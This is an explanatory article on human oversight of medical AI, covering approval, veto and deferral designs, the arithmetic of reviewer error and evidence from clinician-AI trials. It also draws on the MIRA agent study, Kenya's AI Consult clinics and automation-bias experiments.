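# Human oversight of medical AI: keeping a clinician, family member or witness in the final decision

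## What it means for a human to keep the final medical decision

Human oversight of medical AI means that a person keeps some of the final say over what an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommends or does in a patient's care. That person may be the doctor at the bedside, a specialist in another city, a relative, a witness or the patient. Medical AI takes two broad forms. Predictive AI estimates the chance of a disease or future event from scans and records, while generative AI writes text, such as a summary of a patient's notes or a reply to a patient's message. Either kind can advise a person or act without one, and many arrangements lie in between.

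*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates oversight with the case of a patient who may have a bleed in the brain. Software analyses a CT scan of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, looks at the highlighted regions, interprets the scan and decides. If she thinks the software is wrong, she overrides it by replacing its output with a different decision. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention. In the same hospital, a senior radiologist audits past diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the software performs. All three oversee the software, but the radiologist reading the scan is the one who can correct this patient's report before anyone acts on it. According to the 2026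 review *Clinical AI in Radiology*, this is the most common form of human involvement in deployed radiology AI, with radiologists reviewing and editing the output before it enters the official patient record.

### In the loop, on the loop, autonomous

The radiologist in this example is a human in the loop, a person who must review the AI's output before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors, samples or reverses the AI's actions after the AI has acted. An AI system is autonomous when its output takes effect without a person first reviewing that case. An autonomous system can still have a human on the loop, because "autonomous" describes how a single case is handled and "on the loop" describes the supervision around it. For example, if software sends a thousand follow-up messages a day and a nurse checks fifty of them afterwards, every message goes out autonomously, and the nurse is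 on the loop.

The first two arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the human in the loop to a gate, without which no decision comes out, and the human on the loop to a switch, which can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A compulsory sign-off, the formal approval that turns an AI output into the decision, is a gate however routine it has become, while a thirty-minute window in which a doctor may cancel an order is a switch. The two can look alike on a screen, and older scales of automation list them as neighbouring steps. But when the reviewer is busy or asleep, the patient has to wait if the sign-off is compulsory, whereas the AI's choice takes effect if the doctor only has a chance to cancel it.

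An approval gate guarantees only that somebody acted. A doctor who clicks "approve" on every output without forming a view is by definition in the loop but supervises nothing. Baum and Laux reserve the phrase "human oversight" for the corrective role, held by someone who is prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene. Gaube and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, so that a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool and also corrects it is both its user and its overseer. The looser usage fits hospitals better, since often nobody else is available to do the checking. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but they see a conflict because that person must keep the process moving while staying detached enough to doubt it. That person is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

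Official labels do not always follow these definitions. In the United States, physicians report their services with a code set called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software into three classes. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data for a physician to interpret, augmentative software derives a new measure such as a risk score, and autonomous software reaches an interpretation without a physician's involvement. The autonomous class then has three levels:

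- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must implement or reject it.
- At Level II the software must leave a clinician a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens, for instance through an alert.
- At Level III the software starts the action, which continues unless a clinician intervenes.

Level I of the AMA's "autonomous" category still keeps a human in the loop. A hospital that buys "autonomous" software may still have a doctor deciding every case, because the AMA's word refers to how the software reaches its conclusion. The labels matter in practice. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that 43 codes are classified this way, up from one in 2021.

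Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) use different categories again in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*. They distinguish on-the-loop systems, whose actions staff review afterwards, from automated systems, which work at scale and pass exceptions to staff along an established route. There is no need to settle which terms are right if each arrangement is described in more detail than its label provides. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, recommends describing what the machine can do, what the AI may recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who sets goals, approves, overrides and answers for the result.

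### Four choices in any design

An oversight design specifies who the human is, when they act, what power they have and what is being decided. Designers can choose each of these separately, so two hospitals that both advertise "a human in the loop" may differ on all four.

The treating clinician is the obvious person to make the final decision, because she can examine the patient and ask questions. A remote clinician has only the file or image, though he may be better at reading it. A proxy, often a relative, decides for a patient who can no longer decide. A human witness attests that the decision process was carried out properly, without necessarily judging whether the decision is right. Technical definitions tend to leave out patients; Poursoltan and colleagues state that "human" in their scheme means health system staff. Some proposals give patients a role. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025),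 in *AI and Human Oversight*, discuss the idea of patients as "co-reasoners" whose participation prompts doctors to engage more critically with AI outputs. They regard that contribution as mainly psychological and doubt that it can provide systematic oversight without further structure. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (2026) gives patients an earlier and firmer role by requiring their specific authorization before an autonomous system is used.

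A clinician can take part in a decision at several points. Before the AI answers, she can set limits, such as the range within which software may adjust an insulin dose. She can read a scan before seeing the AI's answer, so that she forms her own judgment independently. She can also review each answer before it takes effect. Or she can see only the uncertain or high-risk cases, which the AI passes to her under a deferral rule, leaving the other patients with no human in the loop. The 2024 legal article *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* classes this last arrangement, in which the system makes the medical decision itself but asks for human input in certain instances, as partial automation.

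The last option is a later audit, which usually corrects the system for future patients but comes too late for the decision under review. Elapsed time matters less than whether the output has already taken effect. If a laboratory holds a day's results until a doctor has reviewed the batch, Baum and Laux still count that as intervention in time. Some outputs can also be reversed after they take effect, so a clerk can cancel a wrongly booked appointment the next morning, but nobody can take back an injected dose. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore ask of any on-the-loop system whether staff detect errors while correction is still possible.

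A person may be able to approve or reject an output, edit it, veto it within a set time, or only attest to it. If an inattentive doctor does nothing, an output that needs approval is blocked, while one that is only subject to veto goes through. Editing gives finer control than a yes or no but takes more work. An attesting witness cannot change the content of the decision, but may delay it by refusing to attest. Formal power is of little use without the means to exercise it. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law treats these arrangements, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say that a human can legitimately be held responsible when she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) uses computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute, to distinguish among trivial monitoring, a single human action at the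 end, and sustained interaction between person and AI. It argues that these setups differ greatly in safety and legal status.

The same medical task can be divided differently between physician and software, as in screening for diabetic eye disease. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend that a physician check the AI's findings against the patient's reports and a physical examination, to avoid false positives. Yet one of the American billing codes listed in *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* (2024) covers retinal imaging in which software analyses the picture at the point of care and issues a diagnostic report.

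### Checkable answers and patients' values

The fourth choice, what is being decided, limits what the other three can achieve. Some medical questions have answers that someone can eventually check. A biopsy or a later scan shows whether the shadow on an image was cancer, and so whether the AI and its reviewer were right. But whether doctors should try to restart a frail patient's heart depends partly on a forecast of her chance of survival and her condition afterward, and partly on how she weighs more life against the burdens that might come with it. Doctors can check such forecasts, at least across many patients, but the best available check on the weighing is to compare the decision with wishes the patient has expressed. This is one reason for advance care planning, in which people record their wishes for future treatment in case they later cannot express them.

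Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if she needs one. That assumption is reasonable for nearly everybody, but it makes the estimate wrong for a practising Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions on moral grounds. A reviewer with superb technical skill but no knowledge of the patient would miss the error. Catching this kind of error depends more on who the reviewer is than on how carefully they check.

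Many medical decisions involve both facts and value judgments. Software that looks for skin cancer has a threshold above which it calls a lesion suspicious. Lowering the threshold finds more cancers but also flags more harmless moles. Whether a given mole is cancerous is a factual question, but the choice of threshold also depends on how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable to find one cancer early. Someone made that value judgment before any clinician saw the result.

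The table places the main designs on the four choices. The last column gives a typical decision for each.

| Design | Who | When | Power | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Treating clinician or radiologist | After the AI answers, before effect | Approve, edit, reject | Is there a bleed on this scan? |
| Deferral | Clinician or specialist | Only on cases the AI passes on | Full decision on those cases | Does this screening image need follow-up? |
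| Remote approval | Clinician elsewhere | After the AI answers, before effect | Approve, edit, reject | Should this treatment plan go ahead? |
| Veto window | Supervising clinician | Between recommendation and effect | Stop the action | Should this dose change? |
| Preset limits | Clinician | Before the AI answers | Set the permitted range | How much insulin, within bounds? |
| Later audit | Senior clinician or safety officer | After effect | Correct the system, sometimes the case | Did routine outreach go to the right patients? |
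| Patient or proxy decides | Patient or relative | After the AI advises | Accept or refuse | Should doctors attempt resuscitation? |
| Human witness | Person who attests | While the process takes place | Attest only | Did the patient record these wishes properly? |

### Three aims that people confuse

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a lawmaker might have for keeping a person in a decision, and three of them matter most in medicine. The first is to reduce errors. The second is legitimacy, which is whether those affected see the decision as properly made by someone entitled to make it, regardless of its accuracy. The third is accountability, which means that somebody should answer for the result to the patient and, if necessary, to a court.

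An arrangement can serve one of these aims and fail the others. A radiologist who signs hundreds of reports without looking can be sued over them but catches no errors. Crootof and colleagues adopt the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who takes the blame when the technology fails as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A witness to advance care planning may add much to legitimacy but has no authority to correct a prognosis. A remote specialist may correct errors very well, but if the family never learns that she exists, she adds little to their sense that the hospital treated them properly. Legitimacy often depends on giving reasons. A person can explain a refusal of treatment and listen to the reply, while some AI systems cannot explain their output in terms that even their makers understand. But a clinician who did not follow the AI's reasoning can only explain the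 decision after the fact, and Crootof and colleagues warn that such an explanation may only appear to justify it.

Human review can also serve other aims. A reviewer may be there to slow a process down, to protect jobs, or to act as a stand-in who shows that the institution has done something about the risk. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins. These aims need not be bad, but a hospital that does not say which aim its reviewer serves cannot tell whether the reviewer succeeds.

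### The measures and the kinds of study

Checkable decisions are often measured by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. In an invented example, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 1,000 head scans, 50 of which show a bleed. It finds 45 bleeds and misses 5. It also clears 855 of the 950 patients without a bleed and raises 95 false alarms. A radiologist who sees only the 140 flagged scans can remove false alarms but cannot catch the 5 missed bleeds.

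If she reviews all 1,000 scans, two more rates describe her work. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that she corrects, and the wrongful override rate is the share of its correct outputs that she changes to a wrong decision. With a catch rate of 60% and a wrongful override rate of 2%, she corrects 60 of the software's 100 errors and wrongly changes 18 of its 900 correct outputs, leaving 58 errors. If the software made only 10 errors, at the same rates she would correct 6 and introduce about 20, raising the total from 10 to about 24. A reviewer who improves a mediocre system can therefore make a very good one worse. These totals count a missed bleed and a false alarm equally, although emergency doctors don't consider them equally bad.

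Agreement between reviewer and AI shows little by itself because, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out, a clinician who changes almost nothing may be working with accurate software or may not be checking. Researchers can first measure the software alone through silent deployment, in which it runs in the background and staff never see its outputs. To learn whether the whole arrangement helps patients, they need a comparison. The most reliable is a randomized trial, which assigns patients, clinicians or cases to different arrangements by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in the arrangement. Much of the evidence on legitimacy and blame comes instead from vignette experiments, in which people judge described cases whose details vary at random, such as whether a doctor or the software made the final call. These experiments can isolate the effect of a single detail, but people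 may respond differently when the patient is someone in their own family.

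## When a clinician approves every AI output

Requiring a clinician to approve every output can improve the results of a mediocre AI system but worsen those of a very good one, as the example of 1,000 head scans showed. A general formula gives the point at which review stops helping.

### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and w her wrongful override rate. The AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − c of those errors, which leaves e(1 − c). The AI is right in the other 1 − e of cases, and she turns a share w of those correct answers into mistakes. Adding the errors she misses to the errors she creates gives:

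final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review lowers the error rate if this total is smaller than e, the rate with no reviewer. That happens when the errors she removes, ec, outnumber the errors she adds, (1 − e)w. Solving for e gives the break-even point:

review helps only if e > w / (c + w)

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs (w = 0.03). The table shows the results of her review for 1,000 cases from three systems, rounded to whole cases.

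| AI's error rate | Errors by AI alone | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 5.7% | 57 | 28 | 28 | 57 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 29 | 39 |

With the weakest system, she cuts the error rate from 10% to 7.7%. She makes no difference when the system's error rate is about 5.7%, and she raises the best system's error rate from 2% to about 3.9%. Her skill is the same in every row, but a more accurate system leaves her fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. If the AI erred in only 1% of cases, a reviewer who caught half of its errors would have to spoil fewer than about one in 200 correct answers to lower the error rate.

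Like the head-scan totals, the formula counts all errors equally. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each error she introduces, the break-even point falls from 5.7% to about 0.6%, and reviewing the system with a 2% error rate is worthwhile. If her own errors do ten times the harm instead, the break-even point rises to 37.5%. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors its reviewers catch as well as how many.

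The formula also assumes that each case has one right answer, and that c and w stay the same when the AI improves. The second assumption is doubtful. A better system may leave only errors that are harder to spot, and a reviewer who seldom sees a mistake may look less closely. Both effects would lower the catch rate and raise the break-even point. But a clinician who learns that the software is very accurate may also overrule it less often, which would lower w.

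Whether review appears to help also depends on the comparison. If clinicians working alone err in 15% of cases, the AI errs in 2%, and the reviewer from the table checks the AI's output, the final error rate is 3.9%. Comparing clinicians with and without AI would show that AI cut errors by about three quarters, but comparing the reviewed AI with the AI alone would show that review almost doubled them.

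### Clinician alone, AI alone, and both together

Vaccaro and colleagues separated these two comparisons in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Strong synergy means that the combination performs better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Weak synergy means that it beats only one of them. A hospital that buys software to help its radiologists needs the pair to outperform the radiologists alone. To justify the radiologist's review on grounds of accuracy, it needs the pair to outperform the software alone.

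Across more than 100 experiments in medicine and many other fields, Vaccaro and colleagues found that a human working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. One would expect this pattern, since a reviewer has more to correct when the AI is weak. The experiments predate today's systems, though, and most did not involve clinicians.

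A newer analysis by Liu and colleagues covers 52 studies in health care. Rajiva Gupta, a physician, reports in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI, and some did worse. That gain is worthwhile for a hospital whose clinicians now work without AI, but it does not show that clinicians with AI are more accurate than AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which also summarises the analysis, reports that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. A sign-off queue, where the doctor approves the software's finished work, resembles the hand-off more than the joint assessment.

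Many studies cannot show whether a clinician improves on the AI because they do not report how the AI performed alone. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, selected from 17,463 records. Of the 88 studies about diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of those also reported how the AI performed alone. The other 31 can show only whether AI helps a clinician.

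Strong and colleagues counted 121 studies, about 86%, with positive findings. They caution against treating this as an estimate of how well human-AI teams work, because the count mixes accuracy with speed and user acceptance, and many of the studies took place in controlled settings. Their review also includes 11 studies of administrative work that closely match the sign-off arrangement. In these, the AI drafted notes, billing codes or similar material, and a clinician, coder or pharmacist had to check and authorise it. Only four measured the quality of the output against a correct answer, and three measured time savings objectively. Strong and colleagues add that checking can be hidden work that cancels some of the time saved, and that it can decline into passive approval.

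*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians' sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, while their specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it. At those rates, clinicians using AI would correctly identify 13 more of every 100 people with cancer. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

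The pooled evidence is more limited for language models, the AI systems that read and write text. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in studies comparing clinicians alone, AI alone and clinicians with AI, clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. Three studies that measured time showed no overall saving. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

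### Physicians with GPT-4

A 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, did most to draw attention to the gap between a clinician with AI and the AI alone. It randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases using conventional resources, either alone or with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 of the physicians were attendings, who have finished their training, and 24 were residents, who have not. Each had an hour for up to six cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

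The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the uncertainty around this difference ranges from four points worse to eight points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases, so a physician who copied its answers would probably have scored far higher than the typical physician who had access to it.

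Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test these explanations. It also did not require any physician to start from a GPT-4 answer and then approve or change it, so its evidence on compulsory approval is indirect. The model it tested is now several generations out of date.

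Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close the gap by changing how the physician and the AI worked together. They used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI set out where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. The AI answered first in one group of 27 physicians, while the 43 physicians in the other group answered first and then saw the AI's analysis.

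The average score was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician went first, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the combined scores, so the study found no sign that physicians improved on the AI. Everett and colleagues attribute the gain over physicians without AI to the new way of working rather than to a better model, because the earlier trial used the same cases and scoring, and physicians without AI scored almost the same in both trials. But physicians were not randomly assigned between the two trials, and OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime.

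All 70 physicians belonged to one of the two AI groups, so the 75% score without AI appears to come from the answers that physicians in the second group gave before they saw the AI's analysis. Part of their later improvement could come from looking at the case again. The trial used written cases with a time limit, and Everett and colleagues describe the results as a source of hypotheses rather than confirmation.

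This trial gives a rare look at changes in both directions. After physicians in the second group saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. An average gain can therefore hide harm to some patients. Because the physician answered first and the AI acted as the critic, these figures are not a catch rate and a wrongful override rate. Experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice measure the catch rate more directly, but the researchers set the AI's error rate artificially.

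A second opinion is also less useful if it repeats the first. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the physician went first. Seeing the physician's answer seems to have influenced the AI. A hospital that wants an independent check would therefore have to withhold the physician's answer from the AI until it has given its own.

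Some clinical tasks have no single right answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a randomized trial in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about treating patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, under scoring rules that experts had agreed on in advance. The formula for review does not fit such questions well, because a reviewer may replace one acceptable plan with another, a change that is neither an error nor a correction.

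### MIRA, a system that works without a reviewer

Newer AI systems can take a case from the first question to a treatment plan. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested one called MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action). It works inside a simulated electronic health record, where it can question a patient by text, order and interpret tests, diagnose, prescribe, schedule surgery and arrange admission. The cases came from the records of real emergency patients. A second AI system played each patient and answered only from the documented history.

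MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases, which covered eight diseases. On a subset of 311 cases, Ferber and colleagues compared it with two groups of physicians who worked in the same simulation:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct on the 311 cases |
|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% |
| Four board-certified physicians | 78.1% |
| Four residents and two board-certified physicians | 71.1% |

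Both differences from MIRA were statistically significant. The gap was widest for pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, where MIRA was right in 95.2% of cases and the board-certified physicians in 78.6%. MIRA and the physicians were equally accurate for pancreatic cancer.

Ferber and colleagues checked whether the simulated patient gave away the answer. They examined all 933 conversations that MIRA and the two groups of physicians held, and found none in which the patient revealed the diagnosis prematurely. The physicians' side of the comparison is weaker. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), which used the same results as a benchmark for another system, notes that each of the four board-certified physicians worked through a separate share of the cases. That is about 78 cases each, so the 78.1% depends heavily on four individuals. The paper also notes that the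 diagnosis recorded for an admission can reflect information that became available later, so a physician or MIRA could give an answer that was sensible at the time and still be marked wrong.

The simulation may also have suited software better than doctors. The board-certified physicians requested a physical examination in 87.8% of cases, and MIRA did in 97.1%. At the bedside, a doctor would usually examine a patient with stomach pain without having to remember to request it through a text interface. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* reports that the experts behind MIRA and a similar Google system do not consider them ready for real medicine. But The Decoder notes that both systems run on outdated base models, so the results may understate what current models can do.

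For human oversight, the largest gap in the study is that no physician reviewed MIRA's work. The physicians' own accuracy does not show how well they would review it. Even if their errors, which made up 21.9% of their answers, fell mostly on cases that MIRA got right, they could still be useful reviewers if they knew when to trust their own judgment. But if they replaced MIRA's answer with their own whenever the two differed, accuracy would fall from MIRA's 87.8% to their 78.1%.

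The reviewer in the worked example, who catches half of all errors and changes 3% of correct answers to wrong ones, would reduce MIRA's error rate on the 311 cases from 12.2% to about 8.7%, but her effect would differ greatly by disease. MIRA was wrong in 27.6% of the pneumonia cases in the full set, and she would cut that to about 16%. It missed only two of 148 appendicitis cases, and she would raise the error rate there from 1.4% to about 3.6%. The review rates are invented, and a hospital could not apply these results directly because it does not know before the diagnosis which patients have appendicitis. But they show how reviewing every output could help some patients and harm others.

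### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Written cases and simulations stop at the diagnosis or treatment plan, so researchers have to follow real patients to learn whether they benefit. Some of the best evidence comes from clinics in Kenya run by Penda Health, a Nairobi company that provides primary and urgent care. Clinicians usually review the AI's output, but with Penda's tool, AI Consult, a language model reviews the clinician's work. As the clinician examines the patient and writes notes, the model checks the notes for gaps and mistakes. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a smaller concern and red for a critical one. The clinician decides what to do about every alert.

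*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda developed AI Consult. The first version, in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician requested it. Penda introduced a second version in January 2025 and studied it with OpenAI, which made the underlying model, GPT-4o. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that the study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the care found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer with each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. Patient-reported outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups.

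A second study, a cluster-randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, addressed outcomes more directly. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the global health organisation that sponsored the trial, and his colleagues randomly assigned groups of patients, rather than individuals, to care with or without AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics in and around Nairobi. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that the trial included nearly 10,000 patient visits. Half of the clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do, used the tool, while the others took notes on a computer without it. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes and judged that clinicians with AI Consult made better diagnoses and treatment plans. The tool cost about four US cents per patient.

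The main measure of patient benefit was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. ReachMD, a medical news outlet, reports that failure occurred in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it. WEMU instead reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures with AI Consult. Neither difference was significant. ReachMD may be giving the raw rates and WEMU a figure adjusted for differences between the groups, but neither outlet explains the discrepancy. Both agree that the trial did not establish a benefit to patients.

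The trial also did not rule out a benefit. If each group had about 5,000 visits, each had only about 100 treatment failures. Chance alone could shift the difference between the groups by about half a percentage point in either direction, and a 23% reduction from a 2% failure rate is slightly less than that. Mateen told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, about 14 times as many as this one had.

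The Kenyan studies measured what an AI check adds to a clinician's decision, so they are indirect evidence about sign-off. Both compared clinicians with and without AI. Neither had an arm in which the AI treated patients alone, which would be needed to measure what a clinician's check adds to the AI's decision.

### Why better diagnoses may not improve outcomes

The simplest reason is that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. A child with a cold usually gets better even after a wrong diagnosis, so AI cannot improve that outcome. Only the few patients with serious illness stand to gain, and they barely affect an average across thousands of visits.

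The length of follow-up also matters. WEMU describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The boy started medication and may need surgery. He plausibly benefited, but much of that benefit would come months or years later, and a trial that stopped counting after 14 days would miss it. One case also cannot show how often the tool finds such problems or sends healthy children for needless tests.

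Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The Kenyan panel graded clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in gaps in them. If a clinician had already asked about a cough but recorded the answer only after an alert, her note would score higher while her patient received the same treatment. ReachMD reports improvements in both documentation and treatment planning, so better notes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the grades do not cleanly separate better notes from better care.

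Strong and colleagues point out that finding more disease does not guarantee better results if the thresholds for action, staffing, referral routes and access to treatment stay the same. A correct diagnosis of a heart defect does little for a child whose family cannot reach a specialist. Few studies measure whether patients benefit. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in their review measured patient outcomes in real care.

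Patients with the same diagnosis sometimes need different treatment. In an essay republished by NDTV, the physician Andrew Parsons describes two men of 68 with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy and chooses treatment because he cannot bear to leave the cancer untreated. The other has advanced heart failure, a more immediate threat, and his doctor recommends monitoring. Parsons cites a study of more than 82,000 men with early-stage prostate cancer in which fewer than three in 100 died of it within 15 years, whichever course they chose. For men like these, a more accurate reading of the biopsy may make very little difference, but a better conversation about side effects and anxiety could change how they live. A trial that counted only deaths would not measure that benefit.

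An AI's good advice helps patients only if clinicians act on it. Sofi reports that in the 2025 Kenyan study clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of critical alerts. Two patients died during the study, and following the alerts might have prevented both deaths. In one case the clinician ignored several red alerts. Penda's managers responded by coaching clinicians and tracking the alerts they ignored.

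## Why clinicians miss AI errors and what helps them catch more

Some clinicians at Penda's clinics in Kenya ignored warnings they should have followed. Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong answer from an AI. Automation bias makes this more likely, so clinicians catch fewer of the AI's errors. The value of a compulsory sign-off largely depends on how many they catch. Training and experience do not make clinicians immune to this bias.

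### How a wrong answer gets past a clinician

When a radiologist reads mammograms (breast X-rays) with software that scores how suspicious each one looks, the score becomes her starting point, and her own estimate tends to stay close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring. She may look for features that fit the score and give less weight to those that don't. In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first.

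A long run of correct answers makes a clinician less watchful. If the software errs in 2% of cases and she reads 50 mammograms a day, she will see about one error a day, and her checking will change nothing on the other 49. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human watchfulness is an unreliable basis for safety and suggest designs to support it.

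Checking also takes time. A doctor who wants to verify an AI's summary of a patient's notes has to read the notes, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to outputs that are harder to verify.

Even a doctor with plenty of time cannot correct an error if nothing she sees contradicts it. If an AI summary of a patient's record omits a penicillin allergy, a doctor who reads only the summary will not know about it, though the patient's own doctor might remember. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A doctor relying on the incomplete summary could meet all four conditions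 and still prescribe penicillin.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested scores that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced readers 25% and very experienced readers 46%, so even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. The suggestions did not come from real software, and radiologists may respond differently to a tool they use every day.

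### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when an AI that works well begins to fail. They asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, which mostly meant listening for a heart murmur. The researchers call all 48 physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced physicians. They told every participant that the AI had been right in 96% of cases when its developers validated it.

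Each participant classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the AI's answers so that it was right on 90% of recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer just before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave their own answer and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. Psychologists call this kind of requirement cognitive forcing.

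Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which was right on 90% of the recordings. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than people in the judge-first group had done before seeing its advice. The failing system therefore made people less accurate, even though a person made every final decision.

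Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so participants' accuracy there, 58%, was also the rate at which they caught AI errors. That is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. In the first block, when the AI was good, participants overrode some of its correct answers. They were wrong on about 19% of recordings, and the AI's own errors can explain at most 10 of those 19 points, so at least 9 points must come from recordings that the AI got right.

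Few participants realised that the AI was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues don't describe telling participants whether an answer was right, so the participants' main evidence against the AI was their own reading of each recording. Clinicians at work may also wait weeks to learn how a case turned out, or never find out.

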